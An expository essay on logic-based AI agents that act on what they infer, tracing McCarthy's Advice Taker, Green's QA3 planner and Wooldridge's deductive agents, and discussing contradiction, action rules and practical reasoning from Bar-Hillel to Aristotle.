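# Logic-based agents that act on what they infer: how a conclusion becomes an action, and what this assumes

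## What does it mean for a program to act on what it infers?

A logic-based agent is a computer program that represents its world, its goals and its present situation as sentences in a formal logical language. It derives further sentences from these, and acts when it infers that a certain action, or course of action, is appropriate to its goals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the first such program, the Advice Taker, at a conference in 1958, and later defined the approach in these terms, calling it logical AI (McCarthy, 1999).

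An "agent" here is just a program that can take in information about its surroundings and affect them. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined it doing this through television cameras, microphones, artificial arms and teletypes.

A thermostat is an agent in this thin sense, and people naturally talk about what it "believes" about the room. McCarthy (1987) defended that way of talking in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence*, but a thermostat contains no sentence about the temperature and infers nothing. Many working programs of the 1980s came closer to acting on what they inferred. They kept sentences in memory and produced new ones with special-purpose routines, which their designers had tuned for speed and for the conclusions they expected. Adding a true sentence to such a program could make it work incorrectly.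 A logic-based agent in the full sense uses general rules of inference that apply to any subject.

### Sentences, rules and proofs

Take a program that looks after a greenhouse. It starts from two sentences, its premises:

- The greenhouse is above 30 degrees.
- If the greenhouse is above 30 degrees, then opening the vent is advisable.

In a real program, these sentences would be strings of symbols with an exact grammar, and an interpretation would specify what each string is about and therefore what would make it true. An inference rule allows the program to add a new sentence when it already has sentences of a certain form. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". Here it derives "opening the vent is advisable". The rule depends only on the form of the sentences, so a machine can apply it without knowing what a vent is.

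A proof is a finite arrangement of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The premises and rules together make up a theory, and a sentence is provable in the theory if some proof ends with it. In his lecture notes *Gödel Without (Too Many) Tears*, Smith (2011) also requires that a mechanical routine, such as a computer program, be able to decide in finitely many steps whether a given arrangement of sentences is a proof. He warns that being able to check a proof does not mean being able to tell in advance whether one exists. No general method can tell whether a sentence is provable in a consistent theory that contains even a modest amount of arithmetic. An agent can therefore search for a proof that some action is advisable, find none, and have no way of knowing whether a longer search would have succeeded.

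### Provable and true

Whether a sentence is provable depends on the theory, so a program can prove a sentence that is false in the world. Suppose the greenhouse program also has the premise "if the vent is open, the greenhouse cools down". On a day when the air outside is hotter than the air inside, the program can still prove that opening the vent will cool the plants. The proof is valid, but the premise is false that day, so opening the vent heats the greenhouse and the plants wilt.

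A sentence can also be true when the program cannot prove it. A pipe may have cracked, for example, when none of the program's premises have any bearing on pipes. Adding a premise can fix that, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that adding premises cannot fix every such case. Every consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it leaves some arithmetical sentence that it can neither prove nor disprove, and adding premises leaves other such sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that this does not make any truth unprovable in an absolute sense, though the result is often misread that way. Any sentence that one theory fails to prove is provable in another, if only in one that takes it as a premise, so "the agent can prove it" always means that the theory the agent uses proves it.

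A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Logicians also call a set of rules sound if the rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) proves that the standard rules have this property. So when an agent with standard rules proves something false, at least one of its premises was false.

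Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. The converse is false, since the greenhouse theory with the bad premise about the vent contains no contradiction. Consistency is therefore a weak guarantee, because a consistent theory can still be wrong about nearly everything.

### Why a contradiction proves every sentence

Weak or not, an agent cannot do without consistency. Suppose the greenhouse has two thermometers, one reading 32 degrees and the other 28, and the program stores a sentence from each. It now holds both "the greenhouse is above 30 degrees" and "the greenhouse is not above 30 degrees". Three lines of ordinary reasoning lead from there to disaster:

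1. The greenhouse is above 30 degrees, so either it is above 30 degrees or flooding the floor is advisable.
2. The greenhouse is not above 30 degrees.
3. So flooding the floor is advisable.

The first line relies on the rule that "A" yields "A or B", whatever B may be. The last relies on the rule that "A or B" together with "not A" yields "B". Both rules look harmless, and people use them every day. The same argument would work for any other sentence in place of the one about flooding, a result logicians call explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits an argument for it to William of Soissons, in the twelfth century.

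A mathematician who finds a contradiction in a theory can discard the theory and lose only some time, but an agent may act before the contradiction is found. From an inconsistent theory, the agent can prove that any action is advisable and that not taking it is advisable too. A real program derives only a small fraction of what follows from its premises, so a contradiction may sit in memory for months before a proof uses it, and nobody can predict when that will happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that computers storing large amounts of information quite commonly contain contradictions, because operators mistype entries or because the data come from several sources. Techniques for removing them are limited, and no general algorithm can find them all.

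One remedy is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which explosion fails. Conflicting readings from two thermometers then don't imply arbitrary claims about things other than temperature. Such a logic has to give up some familiar inference, often the one in the third line above. Most designs for agents that search for proofs have kept the standard rules, so they depend heavily on consistent premises.

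### Observing, inferring, acting

The greenhouse program runs in a loop. A routine turns each instrument reading into a sentence and adds it to the premises. The program then applies its inference rules, and if it derives that an action is advisable, it carries the action out. The action changes the greenhouse, and the instruments produce new readings. An action need not be physical. McCarthy and Hayes allowed for plans that include acquiring further information, and for purely intellectual plans, such as a search for a proof.

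Only the middle step of this loop is inference. Logic cannot be used to prove that the thermometer works. The sentence "opening the vent is advisable" is a string in memory, and an action rule has to connect it to a motor before the vent opens. That rule may be written into the theory or into the program that runs the theory.

Acting on a conclusion can also make its premises false. After the vent has been open for an hour, the sentence "the greenhouse is above 30 degrees" may no longer be true. If the program stores the new reading beside the old one without dating either, the two will contradict each other even though both observations were correct. So the sentences must somehow record when they hold.

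### Facts instead of orders

A programmer could skip the inference and write one line, "if the reading exceeds 30, open the vent." The reason to use inference instead lies in the difference between imperative sentences, which give orders, and declarative sentences, which state facts. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1960) observed that people instruct computers mainly with imperatives, but instruct one another mainly with declaratives, plus a few imperatives to say what is wanted.

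McCarthy conceded that imperatives have advantages. They lay out a procedure in advance, so the machine carries it out faster, and they don't require the machine to know anything beforehand. But a declarative sentence can combine with what the program already knows, and it has logical consequences that nobody needs to list. The order of the sentences hardly matters, so people can add facts as afterthoughts, and they need to know very little about the program's current state to do so. McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve a program's behaviour just by telling it things, and he argued that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it.

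He wanted programs to reason from facts such as "Opening the vent cools the greenhouse when the outside air is cooler." From this fact, a program can work out that it should open the vent on a hot afternoon but leave it shut in a heatwave, when the outside air is hotter. It can also explain why the seedlings froze on the night the vent jammed open. The one-line order does none of this, so each new case needs a new order from somebody who knows what the old ones do. McCarthy later called this way of teaching machines "education by brain surgery".

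The history of expert systems, programs meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement, partly supports McCarthy's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the earliest ones consisted entirely of procedural rules, and later generations stored background knowledge in a separate component. A single statement of a general fact could then serve many uses, and the systems could explain their conclusions. This is evidence for storing facts separately, but it does not show that general inference is a good way to use them. McCarthy reported in 1987 that programs relying on general deduction tended to generate many useless conclusions before they reached the one they needed, and that practical systems mostly used more restricted methods.

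### What to know and how to find the answer

McCarthy and Hayes named the two sides of this difficulty. The *epistemological* part of intelligence is a representation of the world that expresses facts from which the solution to a problem follows. The *heuristic* part is the mechanism that works out the solution from those facts and decides what to do. The greenhouse program has an epistemological problem if no premise connects vents with temperature, and a faster computer will not help. It has a heuristic problem if the premises imply that the vent should open but the program is still deriving irrelevant facts about tomatoes at nightfall.

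McCarthy and Hayes described two imaginary programs to separate the two parts. The reasoning program, which needs both parts, searches for a plan that it can prove will solve its problem, then executes it. The Missouri program, whose motto is "Show me", does no searching. A person supplies a proof step by step, and the program checks each step. If the proof establishes that the program ought to do something, the program does it. Since the person finds the proof, the remaining question is which premises would make such a proof possible. This separation works because, as Smith points out, checking a proof is easier than finding one.

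McCarthy and Hayes thought that most earlier work in artificial intelligence had gone into the heuristic part, and they devoted their 1969 paper entirely to the epistemological part. Thirty years later McCarthy judged that neither problem had been solved, and that the epistemological one was more fundamental because its solution would shape the heuristic problems. The dependence runs both ways. Nobody can design a search without knowing what it has to search through, but the 1969 paper already acknowledged that a notation might express every relevant fact and still be impractical to reason with. A designer who discovers this will go back and represent the facts differently.

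A more basic objection is that an intelligent program may not need such sentences. McCarthy held that nobody could implement reasoning about a domain without a logical account of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim controversial and gives machine learning as the obvious counterexample, since the systems it produces typically have no discernible relation to logic. McCarthy and Hayes had admitted that people may only *think* they use facts, and that something intelligent might be organised quite differently, but they called the manipulation of facts their best bet. They thought a rival method, the simulated evolution of programs, might succeed, but considered it dangerous because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand might get out of control.

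### Two literatures

There are two literatures on agents that act on what they infer, with little contact between them. The older one starts from McCarthy's 1958 proposal and deals with programs that reason about the world around them, for example to work out how to get to an airport or whether a boat can be used to cross a river. It was very close to philosophy at first. By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, 35 of the 58 works that McCarthy and Hayes cited in 1969 were in philosophical logic. During the 1980s much of this work became part of knowledge representation, a field of computer science, and researchers almost stopped citing philosophers.

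The newer literature dates from about 2010 and belongs to agent foundations, a line of research on idealised reasoners pursued largely by people who worry about the safety of advanced AI. Its agents reason about a world that contains their own source code. The greenhouse program has no premises about itself. If it is given some, it may be able to prove sentences about what it will do, including "this program will not open the vent", while its decision about the vent still depends on what it proves. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result about theories that can express facts about their own proofs, then becomes relevant, and an agent can take the worse of two actions even though every step of its reasoning was valid.

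## How does a derived sentence set off an action?

McCarthy's proposal for the Advice Taker contains one worked example. A traveller is sitting at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The traveller's car is also at home, so the solution is to walk to the car and drive. McCarthy chose the example to study the kinds of reasoning involved, not as a practical problem, and he wrote out the sentences that lead from the goal to the first movement.

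### From the desk to the airport

In McCarthy's notation, at(x, y) means that x is at y, "I" is the traveller, an arrow means "if ... then", and a comma between conditions means "and". Five premises describe where things are:

- at(I, desk)
- at(desk, home)
- at(car, home)
- at(home, county)
- at(airport, county)

A further premise makes "at" transitive, so that whatever is at the desk is also at home. The premises also include two rules for when the traveller can go from y to z, and the facts that home is walkable and the county is drivable.

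The walking rule yields can(go(y, z, walking)) if y and z lie in the same walkable area and the traveller is at y. The driving rule yields can(go(y, z, driving)) if y and z lie in the same drivable area, the car is at y and the traveller is at the car. Another premise is did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y), which means that the traveller is at y after going from x to y. The goal, want(at(I, airport)), is also a premise.

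McCarthy deliberately left the sentence "it is possible to drive from home to the airport" out of the premises. A county with n known places has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of places, and people surely don't remember a separate sentence for each pair, so he thought it would be cheating to let the machine start with such sentences.

The last three premises would serve for almost any problem of this sort. In McCarthy's numbering they are:

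14. (x → can(y)), (did(y) → z) → canachult(x, y, z)
15. canachult(x, y, z), canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v)
16. x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)

The sentence canachult(x, y, z), whose name is roughly short for "can achieve ultimately", means that when x holds, the traveller can do y, and doing y ultimately brings about z. Premise 15 joins two such sentences into one about a longer plan, where prog(y, u) is the plan of doing y and then u. Premise 16 is the action rule. If x holds now, some plan that starts with y leads from x to w, and w is a goal, then do y.

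The program derives eight propositions from this, in roughly the order below. In them, "walk" is short for go(desk, car, walking), and "drive" is short for go(home, airport, driving).

1. at(I, desk) → can(walk)
2. at(I, car) → can(drive)
3. did(walk) → at(I, car)
4. did(drive) → at(I, airport)
5. canachult(at(I, desk), walk, at(I, car))
6. canachult(at(I, car), drive, at(I, airport))
7. canachult(at(I, desk), prog(walk, drive), at(I, airport))
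8. do(walk)

The transitivity premise is not needed here. The first seven propositions are about what would happen under certain conditions, and they would still follow if the traveller were already at the airport or did not want to go there. Only the eighth depends on the traveller's current location and goal, and deriving it sets off the action.

The derived sentence also prescribes only the walk. When the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected at the conference that such a conclusion could not seriously follow from such premises, McCarthy replied that the intended conclusion was do(walk), not at(I, airport). He said his model was simple, but not so simple that one could "deduce one's way to the airport".

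### Deduce and obey

The eighth proposition is still a string of symbols in memory, so to set off an action, some part of the program has to treat it differently from at(I, desk). McCarthy divided the program's conclusions into declarative and imperative sentences. A deduction routine derives everything that follows in one step from a list of premises. Its single rule combines modus ponens with the substitution of particular names for variables. The program then carries out any imperative it has derived and repeats the cycle.

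An order can act entirely within the computer. The program can obey orders to print a sentence, to move a sentence from one list to another, or to run the "deduce and obey" routine itself. One round of deduction can therefore end by starting another on a different list.

McCarthy needed this because running the deduction routine on everything in the program's memory would take too long, so something has to choose a short list of relevant premises first. In earlier theorem-proving programs, such as the Logic Theory Machine of Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, the designers had built the search methods into the code. McCarthy wanted the search methods to be sentences too. Any intelligence the Advice Taker had would lie in the procedures that choose the lists, not in the deduction routine.

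For the airport trip, he imagined the program starting with a main list that holds only want(at(I, airport)). An observation routine records that the only sentence on the list has the form of a want. The program then runs "deduce and obey" on this observation and a short list of "standing orders", which almost never changes. The resulting orders make it search for stored sentences, first under want(at(I, airport)), where it finds nothing if the trip is new. It then looks under want(at(I, x)), the general problem of getting somewhere, and finds the walking and driving rules. Finally, it looks under want(x) and finds premises 14 to 16.

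So the program retrieves its main action rule from storage, like any other sentence, by obeying earlier orders. Premise 16 is not the only sentence that can produce an order, either. Under want(at(I, x)) the program also finds this one:

- want(at(I, x)) → do(observe(where am I))

Obeying that order supplies the premise at(I, desk). Even the fact about the traveller's location is therefore the result of an action.

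McCarthy had not worked out the contents of the standing orders, and he promised to formalise the search methods in another paper. A computer could soon carry out the derivation. Daniel Bobrow's 1964 thesis, excerpted in *STUDENT*, an entry in the online history of programming languages HOPL, reports that Fischer Black had programmed a system that could do all of McCarthy's Advice Taker problems. Directing the search with sentences proved much harder. Nearly thirty years after the proposal, McCarthy wrote in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* that this goal in particular was still far from realisable.

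### After the walk

Once the traveller reaches the car, at(I, desk) is false, but inference rules can't remove it because they only add sentences. If at(I, desk) stays on the list, the action rule applies to it again, and the program issues another instruction to walk from the desk to the car, even though the traveller is already there.

Adding the new location does not solve the problem, because at(I, car) and at(I, desk) are compatible in this theory. The traveller starts at the desk, at home and in the county all at once, and no premise limits anyone to one place. A designer therefore has no contradiction to detect. The old sentence can remain in the theory indefinitely, and orders can still be derived from it.

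McCarthy's paper offers a partial remedy. Because the traveller still wants to get somewhere, the program can derive the order to ask "where am I" again, and the answer will supply at(I, car). The program can also take at(I, desk) out of use by moving it to another list, but no premise leads it to do so when a new location comes in.

The premises have other gaps of the same kind. As written, premise 16 applies only to plans with two parts, so after the walk the program cannot use it to start the drive, which is a single action. McCarthy noted that the program would need some way to treat one action as a one-step plan, but he had not settled the details. After the drive, at(car, home) is also false, and no premise updates the car's location along with the driver's. The program therefore could not plan the trip back, because the driving rule requires the car to be where the trip begins.

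### Prove the plan, then run it

By 1969 McCarthy had changed the design. He and Hayes described a reasoning program which they considered the same sort of program as the Advice Taker, but its proofs end with a statement of fact that a certain strategy will solve the problem. The proof doesn't have to contain anything like do(y), because the program itself carries out the strategy once it has proved that the strategy will work.

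The reasoning program also executes a whole strategy, while the Advice Taker orders a first step and then deduces again. Because the program runs its strategy to the end, the strategy must allow for information the program does not yet have. McCarthy and Hayes therefore wanted a notation in which one can prove that a strategy is correct even if it contains loops or includes finding something out. They called this an advance on earlier formalisms, including one that Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute was using for a working program.

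McCarthy later credited Green, in *A Lot of Concepts*, with the first paper to use a theorem prover for planning. Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, explained how a program called QA3 extracts a plan from a proof. Suppose an object is at point b in a state of the world called s1, and a robot can push it from b to c and from c to d. Each sentence about location names a state, so "the object is at b in s1" is still true after the object has moved, and the program need not withdraw it. (McCarthy's situation calculus, a notation in which actions lead from one situation to another, works in the same way.)

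A person gives QA3 a conjecture to prove: there is a state in which the object is at d. QA3 assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

1. Suppose that in no state is the object at d.
2. Then in no state is it at c, because pushing it from c would bring it to d.
3. Then in no state is it at b, because pushing it from b would bring it to c.
4. But it is at b in s1, which is a contradiction.

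While it does this, QA3 keeps a record of the state it is looking for and adds to it at each step. At the end the record is, slightly abbreviated, push(c, d, push(b, c, s1)). Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object from b to c and then from c to d.

A proof that the goal is reachable does not always yield a plan a robot can carry out. Green gave the example of an action i that takes a robot from a to either b or c, with no way to know beforehand which. From b, action j leads to the goal, and from c, action k does. QA3 can prove that the goal is reachable, but the answer it extracts is "i then j, or i then k", which the robot cannot carry out because the choice between j and k is left open. Green's remedy was to add sentences describing a test of the robot's location and a conditional operation, and to instruct the prover to reject answers that still contained an "or".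 The plan then becomes "do i, then if at b do j, otherwise do k".

Running the plan on a real robot required more procedures outside the logic. The robot at Stanford Research Institute had no arm, only a bumper, and the things it pushed tended to slip on an uneven floor. Green concluded that the robot needed a large loop around the prover, in which it would make a plan, push, back up, look where the object had gone, and compare that with where it should be. If the push had failed, the observed position would become the starting point for a new proof. The loop also allowed cruder axioms, which made the proofs shorter.

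Green thought one could formalise this whole loop in logic, including the calls to the theorem prover, but he did not attempt it. He had written a logical description of the prover's own problem-solving strategy, which is close to what McCarthy had wanted in 1958, but the program was far from able to prove anything useful with it.

### A program that waits for proofs

The Missouri program does not search for proofs, so it acts only when someone gives it one. In a greenhouse at 32 degrees, it would leave the vent shut until someone supplied the proof, even if it had every premise it needed in memory. That person controls when the program acts and which of its provable conclusions it acts on. The premises still limit what the person can make it do, as long as they are consistent and the person cannot add new ones.

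McCarthy and Hayes wrote that the Missouri program acts when it is "convinced" that it *ought* to perform an action, whereas the reasoning program has to prove only that a strategy will work. Their description leaves open whether "ought" is part of the Missouri program's logical language or an informal way of saying that the strategy provably works. If it is part of the language, the program's theory must contain a premise that leads from what works to what the program ought to do, much as premise 16 leads to do(y). If it is informal, the program itself supplies that step, as the reasoning program does.

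### A loop over the possible actions

Many students of the subject meet a much simpler wiring first. In the chapter *Deductive Reasoning Agents* of the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems*, Michael Wooldridge describes an agent with a database of sentences about the current state of the world, a set of rules, and a list of the actions it can perform. The rules have conclusions of the form Do(a), where a is an action. To choose what to do, the agent runs this procedure:

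1. Go through the actions one by one. If Do(a) is provable from the database and the rules, return a.
2. If that yields nothing, go through the actions again. If "not Do(a)" is *not* provable, return a.
3. If that yields nothing either, return no action.

Payne (2013), in lecture slides also titled *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, describes the first pass as a search for an action the rules explicitly prescribe and the second as a search for one they do not exclude.

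Wooldridge's example is a cleaning robot in a room of nine squares, with coordinates from (0,0) to (2,2). It can suck up dirt, move forward one square, or turn right. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in their own slides called *Deductive Reasoning Agents*, give these rules for it:

- If the robot is on a square with dirt, Do(suck).
- If it is at (0,0) or (0,1), facing north, and there is no dirt there, Do(forward).
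- If it is at (0,2), facing north, and there is no dirt there, Do(turn).
- If it is at (0,2) and facing east, Do(forward).

Suppose there is dirt at (0,2) and (1,2), as in a diagram of Payne's, and the robot starts at (0,0) facing north.

| Step | Square | Facing | Dirt here? | What the robot can prove | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0,0) | north | no | Do(forward) | forward |
| 2 | (0,1) | north | no | Do(forward) | forward |
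| 3 | (0,2) | north | yes | Do(suck) | suck |
| 4 | (0,2) | north | no | Do(turn) | turn |
| 5 | (0,2) | east | no | Do(forward) | forward |
| 6 | (1,2) | east | yes | Do(suck) | suck |
| 7 | (1,2) | east | no | nothing about what to do | ? |

Between steps, a separate function updates the database. Nebel and colleagues define it as deleting the old sentences about position, direction and dirt and then adding new ones. The Advice Taker lacked this way of withdrawing sentences. The function deletes them through ordinary programming rather than inference, and this works because the designers decided in advance which kinds of sentence go out of date.

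To derive Do(forward) when the square at (0,0) is clean, the robot must prove that there is no dirt there. In standard logic, the absence of a sentence about dirt does not prove that the floor is clean. Either the sensor routine has to store "there is no dirt at (0,0)", or the program has to treat whatever it has not stored as false.

The order of the actions can matter even in the first pass. The rule for facing east at (0,2) does not mention dirt. If dirt falls on that square just after the robot has turned east, both Do(forward) and Do(suck) are provable. Wooldridge lists the actions as turn, forward, suck. A robot that tries them in that order proves Do(forward) first and drives away from the dirt.

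### When no rule applies

At step 7 the robot is on a clean square for which the list above has no rule. Wooldridge's full robot would have more rules, which the book's example covers with "and so on", but any set of rules written by hand may leave gaps. The first pass finds no action. In the second, the robot checks whether it can prove "not Do(turn)". It cannot, because none of its rules forbids anything, so it turns.

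The robot now faces south on the same clean square, and the same thing happens again, so it keeps turning on the spot forever. If "forward" came first in the list, it would drive to (2,2) and then keep trying to drive through the wall. If "suck" came first, it would keep vacuuming the same clean square. When the rules don't cover a case, the robot's action depends on the order in which someone happened to list the actions.

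The fallback permits every action that the theory does not provably forbid, so a robot with no rules would still act. To make it stay still, a designer has to add enough prohibitions for it to prove "not Do(a)" for every action on the list. By contrast, the reasoning program has nothing to execute if it finds no proved strategy, and the Missouri program does nothing if nobody gives it a proof.

A prohibition can contradict an instruction. Suppose the owner doesn't want noise at night and adds the rule "if it is night, not Do(suck)". On a dirty square at night, the robot can now prove both Do(suck) and "not Do(suck)". With standard rules of inference, a contradiction proves every sentence, including Do(turn). If "turn" comes first in the list, the robot turns in the first pass, as if a rule had prescribed it. A designer who wants a prohibition to override an instruction has to write the exception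 into the instruction, as in "if there is dirt and it is not night, Do(suck)".

Both passes also require the program to show that some sentences have no proof. In the first pass, it must show that Do(turn) has no proof before it can move on from "turn" to "forward". With nine squares and four directions, it can check every case. For richer theories, no general method can show that a sentence has no proof, so the loop may never get past its first action.

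### Premise or part of the program?

The Advice Taker's main action rule is a premise, while the reasoning program's is part of the code that runs the theory. In Wooldridge's procedure, the rules that prescribe particular actions are premises, but the fallback is code. The fallback could not easily be a premise because it depends on the absence of a proof, and a premise could express that condition only in a theory that can describe its own proofs.

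Every design needs some code. The Advice Taker still needs a routine that carries out sentences beginning with "do". Adding the premise "if do(y) is derived, carry out y" would not replace that routine, because the premise would be just another sentence in memory.

McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve a program by telling it things, and making the rule a premise fits that aim. Somebody could tell the Advice Taker a new rule, such as one for asking directions when lost, and the program would start to follow it. But somebody would have to rewrite the part of the reasoning program that executes strategies so that it chose the proved strategy needing the fewest resources instead of the first one it found.

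But this advantage is limited. In standard logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, so telling the program new things can add orders for it to obey but can't remove any. If someone tells the Advice Taker about taxis, and even that a taxi would be cheaper today, it will still derive the order to walk to the car. To stop it, somebody must remove premise 16 or replace it with a more careful version.

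The choice also affects what the theory is about. An order is neither true nor false, so if do(y) is an order, it is unclear what it would mean for premise 16 to be true or for a theory containing it to be sound. If do(y) instead means "the program does y", premise 16 is a claim about the program's own behaviour, and the program makes it true by acting on its conclusions. This question does not arise for the reasoning program, because its proofs can be entirely about what strategies would achieve. Researchers in agent foundations later found a more pressing reason to keep the action rule outside the theory, since an agent that can prove what it will do may use that proof in deciding what to do.

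## Why is a proof that an action would work a reason to do it?

When McCarthy presented the Advice Taker in 1958, Bar-Hillel found it "rather incredible", in *Discussion of the Paper*, that sound deduction could lead from the premises to the instruction to walk to the car. He did not deny that walking to the car and driving would get the traveller to the airport, but a taxi might be cheaper, or the traveller might cancel the flight or do a hundred other things. The premises also left out time, although the right course surely depends on when the traveller has to be at the airport, how far away it is and how fast the car goes.

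Oliver Selfridge, another early researcher in artificial intelligence, objected that nobody ever draws correct conclusions from correct premises, and that the only fair test of the program was whether it worked the way McCarthy wanted. Bar-Hillel thought this was irrelevant if the program was supposed to reach its conclusions by faultless deduction. McCarthy confirmed that the logic was meant to be faultless, though nobody could guarantee the premises. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the conceptual difficulties arose even in the simple one.

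McCarthy was right on the narrow point that the derivation is valid. Under premise 16, the Advice Taker's main action rule, the agent is to take the first step of a plan that leads to a goal, so the instruction to walk follows by ordinary logic. The option of taking a taxi can only be a reason to reject one of the premises, and premise 16 is the obvious candidate.

McCarthy's caveat about premises does not quite cover premise 16. The premise that the car is at home may be false because somebody has borrowed the car, and the traveller can correct it by looking out of the window. Premise 16 is about what to do given the facts, so the traveller could not correct an error in it that way.

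### What premise 16 allows

Premise 16 applies to any plan that is sufficient for any goal. Suppose a neighbour offers to drive the traveller to the airport in exchange for the traveller's house. Signing over the house and then riding with the neighbour would get the traveller from the desk to the airport. The program can prove from true premises that this plan would work, so it derives the order to sign over the house.

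The program doesn't choose between this plan and the others. From Premise 16 it derives an instruction to take the first step of every two-part plan that it proves will work, and it carries out every instruction it derives. With facts about the car, taxis and the neighbour all on its list, it would walk to the car, ring for a taxi and sign over the house, all for the same trip. Bar-Hillel worried that the program would overlook the cheaper taxi, but knowing about taxis would not stop it from walking to the car.

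A second goal causes a different problem, because the program can derive orders that conflict. Suppose water is pouring into the cellar, and the traveller also wants the cellar valve closed. The program can prove that walking to the cellar and turning the valve will close it. It now derives one order to walk from the desk to the car and another to walk from the desk to the cellar, and nobody can carry out both at once.

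If no other premise rules out doing both walks, the theory stays consistent, and the program carries out the orders in whatever sequence it derives them. It walks to the car, then tries to walk from the desk to the cellar, although it is no longer at the desk. A careful designer might add the premise that ordering one walk excludes ordering the other. That makes things worse, because the theory then proves a contradiction, from which an order to do anything follows.

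A sensible person would close the valve and then drive. Premise 16 does not lead to this plan, because it deals with one goal at a time. A rule that merges two wants into a want for both would let the program look for a joint plan. But the program could still derive the orders for the separate goals, since in standard logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. And if there is only time for one of the two errands, no joint plan exists.

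If do(y) means "y should be done", these cases are counterexamples to premise 16, and the argument for walking to the car is valid but unsound, though its conclusion may still be right. Bar-Hillel agreed that people quite often reach right conclusions from false premises, but he thought it was bad advice to let a machine do so consistently.

### Repairing the rule

An obvious repair is to order an action only if it begins the *best* plan. This rules out signing over the house, and also walking to the car if a taxi is cheaper. But the program then has to prove something about every alternative. Besides the premises that driving costs 10 and a taxi 15, it needs a premise that there is no third option, such as a ride with a friend who is leaving for the airport, and it will seldom have good grounds for that premise.

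Ties are also a problem. If two plans tie for best, neither is better than all the others, so the program stays at the desk. If the rule requires only that no other plan be better, the program starts both. The comparison must also include plans that do not reach the goal. When every way of getting to the airport costs more than the trip is worth, it is best to cancel the flight, as Bar-Hillel suggested.

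The philosopher Bruce Aune doubts that one can normally deduce such choices. In *Formal Logic and Practical Reasoning*, he says that a person can deduce the decision to adopt a means if it is the only one that will achieve the end. If several would, the fact that one is the easiest does not entail the decision to use it, unless somebody artificially adds a premise about which means are preferable in general. Aune regards a choice as a "logically free" act that expresses the person's preferences, though others can still judge it reasonable or rash. This is a fair description of people, but a program has only the preferences that somebody gives it or some process produces in it. For a program, the need to add a premise about preferences is therefore not much of an objection, because supplying one is part of the designer's job.

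A less demanding rule might be enough. *Practical Reasoning And Multi-Party Deliberation* (2014) argues that a means can support a practical inference by being necessary, the best, or good enough. "Good enough" might mean any plan that costs less than 50. The program then doesn't have to search for the best plan, but the car and the taxi both qualify, so the rule requires taking both unless another routine picks one.

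Restricting the rule to necessary means would exclude both the car and the taxi, since neither is necessary. Even taking a necessary means can be a mistake. *Desires in Practical Reasoning* (2006) argues that the inference from a desired end to a necessary means is defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it without showing any premise to be false. A rational plan may leave some desires unsatisfied. For example, if the only road to the airport is flooded, the traveller should give up the flight.

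That suggests making "should" defeasible. The program would conclude that it should walk to the car unless it finds a reason not to, much as it might handle exceptions to rules about the effects of actions. This improves on premise 16, because telling the program about a cheaper taxi could then stop it from walking.

It works less well for the flight and the flooded cellar, where each goal is a reason not to pursue the other. A cautious defeasible logic draws neither conclusion, so the traveller does neither. A bolder one permits either conclusion, so something else must choose between them. A designer could rank floods above flights, but that would wrongly put a dripping tap ahead of a flight to see a dying parent. To get the ranking right in every case, the designer would have to specify how much each outcome matters.

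At that point it is simpler to compare the outcomes directly. The program uses logic only to prove what each plan would lead to. A separate routine gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and carries out the plan whose outcome has the highest utility. Suppose the traveller has time for only one errand, and that a dry cellar has a utility of 100, catching the flight has a utility of 60, and losing the house has a utility of −10,000.

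| Plan | Proved result | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drive at once | flight caught, cellar flooded | 60 |
| Close the valve | flight missed, cellar dry | 100 |
| Trade the house for a lift | flight caught, cellar flooded, house lost | −9,940 |
| Stay at the desk | flight missed, cellar flooded | 0 |

The program closes the valve. All four results can be provable without contradiction, because none of them is about what the program should do. The program takes the best of the plans it has proved something about, and it doesn't have to prove that no better plan exists.

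This handles both of premise 16's failures, and the proof-searching agents studied in agent foundations choose their actions in much this way. But somebody has to supply the numbers, and the program may never examine a better plan. If a plan might fail, the program also needs probabilities, which the argument so far has not used.

It also suggests that a proof that an action would work is a reason to do it in the same way that a low price is a reason to buy something. The proof counts in favour of the action, but other considerations may outweigh it.

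Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, similarly argues that deontic logic, the logic of "ought", covers only a small part of practical reasoning. Deontic logic, as philosophers traditionally conceive it, describes the states an agent should try to stay in, but practical reasoning also involves planning, selecting, committing to and executing actions.

### Can an action be a conclusion?

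Even a program that has compared every plan correctly still has to act on its conclusion. Philosophers were arguing about this last step long before such programs existed.

In *De Motu Animalium*, Chapter 7, Aristotle asks why thought sometimes leads to action and sometimes does not. He writes that two premises lead to a truth in scientific reasoning, but in practical reasoning, whose pattern is called the practical syllogism, the conclusion is an action. In one example, a person needs a covering, and a coat is a covering, so the person needs a coat. A person ought to make what they need, so the person makes a coat. If the coat requires B first, and B requires A, the person starts with A.

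The Advice Taker's derivation has much the same structure. Aristotle divides the premises of action into those about the good and those about the possible. In McCarthy's theory, want(w) serves as a premise about the good, and the sentences about what a plan can achieve serve as premises about the possible. The traveller also begins with the first step, the walk.

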